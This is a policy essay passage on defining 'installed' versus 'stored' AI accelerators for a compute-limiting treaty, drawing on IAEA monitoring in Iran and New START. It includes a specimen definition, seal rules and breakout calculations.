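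The agency lost track of centrifuges in storage long before it lost access to those in the halls. The 2015 nuclear deal provided for continuous monitoring to confirm that stored centrifuges either stayed in storage or replaced failed ones. Iran stopped allowing this in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the agency's cameras and other equipment for monitoring the deal. In May 2025, inspectors could still enter the enrichment halls and count cascades, but the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made and said it could not restore that knowledge.

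After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, the IAEA also lost access to the halls. The September edition of its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) could describe only the situation before the attacks, when Iran had 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges. The agency's verification work in Iran stopped again after 28 February 2026, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026).

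## Combining the tests into a counting rule

A treaty can combine the four tests in three ways. A *joint rule* counts an accelerator as installed only if it meets all four tests. An *alternative rule* counts an accelerator as installed if it meets any one of them. Under a *single-test rule*, one physical test decides whether the accelerator is installed, and inspectors use the others as evidence.

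At the imaginary site with 10,000 accelerators, 5,300 can compute something today. A joint rule counts only 3,000, because it leaves out chips that have no scale-out network or don't report telemetry. An alternative rule counts 8,800, including 3,500 in crates or unpowered racks.

Suppose each of the four tests independently misses one working chip in ten. A joint rule, which requires a chip to pass every test, then misses 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the working chips. An alternative rule, which requires a chip to pass only one, misses 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If each test also wrongly counts one idle chip in ten, again independently, the alternative rule wrongly counts 34% of the idle chips and the joint rule 0.01%.

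Cheating makes the joint rule even worse, because an owner can keep a chip out of the count by making it fail whichever test is easiest to fail. For example, the owner can block telemetry reports without losing any computing time. Under the alternative rule, the chip would have to fail all four tests, and a running chip can't fail the power test. Inspectors would still have to find a hidden chip, but once they did, the owner couldn't argue that it was in storage.

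Under a cap on installed chips, the joint rule favours owners with large reserves or secret sites. The alternative rule favours their rivals and disadvantages companies like Amazon that have finished racks but no power for them yet. Under a limit on reserves, the alternative rule becomes the easier one to evade, because an owner could stop spare chips from counting as spare by mounting them in any chassis.

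A compromise rule that required any two of the four tests would still badly miscount some chips. H100 cards running in an open frame, with no fast links and no reporting software, would count as stored because they meet only the power test. The error arises because adding up tests gives them equal weight when some are more informative than others.

The best candidate for a single-test rule is a physical connection to an electricity supply, whether or not the supply is on, because no chip can run without that connection. This rule's main error is counting chips that are connected but idle, which the owner can correct by disconnecting them. Inspectors can still use serial numbers, meters and signed reports as evidence. If a meter fails or the owner blocks the reports, inspectors have less evidence, but the chips' legal status doesn't change.

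### When a chip starts and stops counting

A chip should count from an event that other countries can see and the owner can't quietly undo, like the closing of a silo door under New START. Plugging in a rack doesn't qualify, because it happens indoors and takes minutes to reverse. Inspectors can fix this by sealing the power inlet of every rack before it leaves the factory. The owner then has to break the seal to connect the rack, and only an inspector can replace the seal.

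The number of seals would be manageable. Scher and colleagues cite an International Atomic Energy Agency figure of more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities worldwide. With 72 accelerators to a rack and one seal per rack, 23,000 seals would cover about 1.66 million accelerators. Loose modules and eight-chip servers would need more seals per chip, although inspectors could seal a whole storeroom at once.

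Scher and colleagues' draft requires the parties to track new chips "until they are installed" in declared clusters, but "installed" is not among its 20 definitions. Installation is the point at which the people who follow shipments hand over responsibility for the chips to the people who monitor data centres. If the two groups understood the word differently, a rack waiting in a hall for electricity might be nobody's responsibility.

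It should be harder to remove chips from the installed count than to add them. If unplugging a rack were enough, owners could unplug racks the day before each count. A treaty could instead count chips as stored only 30 days after the owner has removed the rack's power connectors and inspectors have confirmed the removal and sealed the inlet. Chips in a newly connected rack would still count as installed immediately.

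The waiting period also prevents owners from evading the cap by buying twice as many chips as it allows and running half by day and half by night. No chip is ever off for 30 days, so all of them count. The drawback is that honest owners who take a rack out of use must wait 30 days before its chips stop counting.

Removing a chip from the *total* count should be harder still, since inspectors would have no warning if a chip they no longer counted reappeared. Scher and colleagues would require certified destruction, and would also prohibit the salvage or resale of parts unless their technical body authorises it. New START likewise counted a launcher until its owner had eliminated or converted it by an agreed procedure.

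### Presumptions, exemptions and missing evidence

Inspectors can't open every server, but presuming that each closed one is full would usually give a count close to the true number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, finds that most of Nvidia's AI chips are in servers and that its Blackwell chips are overwhelmingly in 72-chip racks. For the seven racks in Nvidia's sample output, the presumption would give 504 accelerators, 2.4% more than the 492 the software found. An owner with many empty places could ask inspectors to confirm a lower number.

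The presumption should apply only in computer rooms. Before sealing stored servers, inspectors should check a sample of them in case the owner has moved the chips elsewhere.

Exemptions for testing and repair need a ceiling, just as New START limited test bombers to ten. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a party with 80,000 accelerators would replace 360 chips a year. If each failed chip is away for four weeks, about 28 are out at any time, or 111 if every fault takes out a four-chip tray. A ceiling of 0.5%, or 400 chips, would easily cover these and leave room for some racks under test at a factory. If exempt chips still count toward the total, as New START's test launchers did, a party can't enlarge its overall stock by relabelling chips as exempt.

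A chip should count as installed when evidence is missing. Scher and colleagues' draft instead defaults to switching off hardware that inspectors can't verify. The two defaults are compatible, because one decides how to count a chip and the other decides what its owner may do with it. A treaty could also borrow a rule from New START. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a party that expected its own actions to look ambiguous had to reassure the other side, for example by explaining them in advance. An owner about to move 200 racks into a hall for storage would have good reason to say so first.

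### A specimen definition

These devices fit into a short article. The numbers are only illustrations:

1. An accelerator is *installed* unless it is stored or exempt under this article.
2. An accelerator is *stored* if it is at a declared site, has no connection to an electricity supply that could run it, and has been under an inspectors' seal for 30 days.
3. A new accelerator that inspectors seal at the factory is stored from that moment. No stored accelerator may spend more than 30 days in transit between declared sites.
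4. A stored accelerator becomes installed when anyone other than an inspector breaks its seal or connects it to such a supply.
5. A server in a computer room holds as many accelerators as its model can take, unless inspectors have confirmed a lower number.
6. At any time, a party may exempt up to 0.5% of its accelerators for testing or repair.
7. Every accelerator, including an exempt one, counts toward the party's total from the time it leaves the factory until inspectors certify its destruction.

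Under this definition, a chip counts as installed unless its owner proves that an exception applies, so a chip in an undeclared building is installed even if nobody knows whether it is running. A separate annex would have to define "accelerator" and "server" by what they do, so that an open frame full of cards counts as a server.

A *rack without networking* counts as installed if it has a power connection. This is right for a rack with a working scale-up fabric, which can train a model by itself. It is harsher on an owner whose optical parts are months late, because the rack uses up allowance while doing little. That owner can disconnect the rack, have it sealed and get the allowance back after 30 days. An owner who keeps it connected instead presumably has some use for it.

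A cluster that is switched off still counts as installed while its power connectors are in place, because operators could restart it the same day. The owner may object that the machines are idle, and a meter might confirm this, but the status doesn't change. To change it, the owner has to send people to disconnect the power at every rack, and send them again to reconnect it.

A *crated server* counts as stored if inspectors have sealed it and it is at a declared site or on its way to one. An identical server in an undeclared warehouse counts as installed, even though it is doing no computing. This misclassification is deliberate, because it gives the owner a reason to declare the warehouse, which is only a small burden. Amazon, for example, would have to declare its intermediate warehouses and admit inspectors, but its racks there would then no longer count against its country's allowance.

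The article depends heavily on inspectors. If a country expelled them, much as Iran removed the IAEA's cameras in 2022, nobody could check the seals. A treaty could count any seal that can't be checked as broken, which would immediately put a country with a large reserve over its cap. The country could still use the chips, but the other parties wouldn't have to argue about whether it had broken the treaty.

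### Two limits

The specimen definition supports two caps, one on installed accelerators and a higher one on all accelerators. Suppose a party may have 70,000 installed and 80,000 in total, the same proportions as New START's 700 and 800. If the party is at both limits and brings its whole reserve into use, it increases its working accelerators by

10,000 ÷ 70,000 ≈ 14%.

Without the higher cap, the increase depends on how many chips the party has been able to buy. The table shows the effect on a training run that would take 100 days on 70,000 accelerators. It assumes that progress is proportional to the number of chips and that new chips can join the run partway through. The last column assumes that technicians can bring 1,000 stored accelerators, or about 14 racks, into use each day.

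| Reserve | Accelerators after breakout | Increase | Run time if all start at once | Run time at 1,000 more a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (total cap of 80,000) | 80,000 | 14% | 87.5 days | 88 days |
| 70,000 (no total cap) | 140,000 | 100% | 50 days | 67.5 days |
| 210,000 (no total cap) | 280,000 | 300% | 25 days | 67.5 days |

The last two run times are the same because the run ends before technicians have connected all of the smaller reserve. The whole run needs 100 × 70,000, or 7 million, accelerator-days. With 1,000 more accelerators joining each day, the time *t* in days satisfies

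70,000*t* + 500*t*² = 7,000,000,

which gives about 67.5 days. By then 67,500 stored chips have joined, and any beyond that number make no difference to this run. How fast a party can connect its chips therefore matters as much as how many it has. Seals and missing connectors help by slowing the work, although the total cap does more. Even if the party with 10,000 spare chips could connect them all overnight, it would save only 12.5 days.

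A party also couldn't use the reserve quickly without enough spare electricity. At the design power of a GB300 rack, 10,000 more accelerators need about 19 megawatts before cooling, and 67,500 need about 127 megawatts. However, other parties shouldn't rely on an electricity shortage that the treaty doesn't control.

Both caps should be in H100-equivalents instead of numbers of chips. If the 70,000 installed chips were H100s and the 10,000 in storage were GB200s, which train about 2.4 times as fast by Meta's planning figures, the breakout would add 14% to the number of installed chips but 34% to their training capacity.

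The gap between the caps also has to leave room for replacing old chips, as well as for repair spares. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so a party with 80,000 chips would replace about 13,000 to 27,000 a year. Each new chip counts from when it leaves the factory, and each old one counts until inspectors certify its destruction. If a party replaced 20,000 a year in four batches, 5,000 new chips would arrive while the 5,000 old ones still counted, which would take up half the gap. A party that destroyed old chips slowly could use up the rest without hoarding any.

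A limit on production would support the higher cap. Scher and colleagues' draft would let its governing council cap the world's annual output of AI chips at a level that allows for replacement and modest growth. Like New START's limit of 800, the production limit is meant to guard against breakout.

### Counting every chip from the factory gate

A treaty could avoid having to define "installed" by dropping the category and counting each accelerator, wherever it is, from the day it leaves the factory until its certified destruction. Scher and colleagues' draft comes close to this.

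The main argument against looser rules for stored chips is that storage is easy to reverse. According to Epoch AI, going from delivery to operation "can take weeks or months", and that includes ordinary commercial delays. A government in a hurry might be faster. If stored chips could be running within weeks, a limit that excludes them would give other countries only that long to respond.

A total is also easier to verify than an installed count because nearly all advanced chips pass through a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan dominates both the fabrication and the advanced packaging of frontier AI chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction and compares it to the accounts inspectors keep of nuclear material.

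Estimates from public information already show that sales records reveal the owners of AI chips more readily than their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. A related project identified the buildings for only 15% of them, though the comparison exaggerates the gap because that project looked only for large sites.

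Installed counts can be disputed even when they draw on inside information. In August 2026 The Guardian reported, from internal documents, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million accelerators installed. Microsoft called the estimates inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026), and it doesn't publish its own figure. Zitron, who worked on the investigation, writes in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that he couldn't establish whether the number covered all of the company's GPUs or left out some that served OpenAI. Inspectors would have better access than journalists, but they would also have to determine what the owner's list leaves out.

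If chips count from the factory gate, the treaty still has to say whose total they belong to in transit, because many go first to a company that builds servers, perhaps in another country. Watching the gate is also harder than it was for missiles. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside a former missile plant could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry one. Accelerators are much easier to hide, so inspectors would have to count them inside the plant. Millions of chips left the factory long ago, so the first total would depend on what their owners declared.

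Supporters of a separate category have three replies. One is that stored chips do no computing, yet a single cap would treat Amazon's warehoused racks like racks in the middle of a training run. Some stored chips are also far from use because their owners lack powered buildings to put them in. Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, argues that buyers take years to install Nvidia's GPUs, though his evidence is incomplete and mostly about Microsoft. Even if he is right about the average, a treaty has to account for an owner who has deliberately kept a powered hall empty.

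Another reply is that owners need spares. They do, but repairs require well under 1% of the stock. Replacing old chips requires a larger allowance, which the parties could provide by setting a single cap slightly higher.

A single cap of 80,000, however, would let the party run all 80,000 accelerators every day. With two caps, it can run 70,000 and hold the other 10,000 in reserve, which reduces computing in normal times but allows a 14% jump if the party breaks out. A single cap of 70,000 would prevent both the extra computing and the jump, but an owner would have to shut down working chips to make room for new ones. The category is therefore worth having only if the parties want to let each other own more chips than they run each day.

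The best argument for a separate category is that it makes preparations visible. If chips have the same status in a crate and in a running cluster, an owner can connect 10,000 of them without changing any number in the register. Under the specimen definition, connecting them breaks seals on about 139 racks, and each broken seal is recorded as a change of status. Scher and colleagues' draft makes some preparations visible without a separate category, because the technical body must approve every transfer and inspectors may watch it. But connecting a rack that is already in its hall isn't a transfer, so these checks don't cover it.

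A treaty could cap only the total number of chips, installed or not, and keep a register of which ones are installed. A disagreement about whether one rack is installed would then affect the register but not compliance with the cap. The parties would still need a definition of "installed", but it could be less precise.

The most extreme option is to destroy chips instead of storing them. Scher and colleagues accept that this would lengthen the time to breakout, because a country would first have to build its own chip industry, which would be slow and conspicuous. But they don't think the extra time clearly justifies losing the chips while tracking remains feasible.

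### Matching the rule to the purpose

If a treaty restricts only very large training runs, it can leave out racks that can't join a cluster. At full speed, a single GB200 rack would need 19 years to reach the American executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only ten weeks to reach the 10²⁴ at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit a run. At the higher threshold, it makes sense to count a rack only if it has both power and a network connection suitable for training, provided that the racks left out are physically isolated. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and external links that are fast enough to deliver text but too slow for training. At the lower threshold, even an isolated rack is a problem, so the treaty should count it as soon as it has power.

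Networks matter much less when the aim is to limit total capacity. The parties could count chips as installed once they are connected to power and set two caps, or they could use a single count of all chips that have left the factory if they are willing to give up an idle reserve. The single count is simpler and harder to cheat, and it eliminates disputes about whether a chip is installed.

A single total is the least useful rule for early warning, because it stays the same throughout a breakout. The parties would want separate figures for chips that are in storage, in halls without power, connected, and running, like the IAEA's separate totals for centrifuges at Natanz. They could exchange those figures even if they never agreed on a cap.
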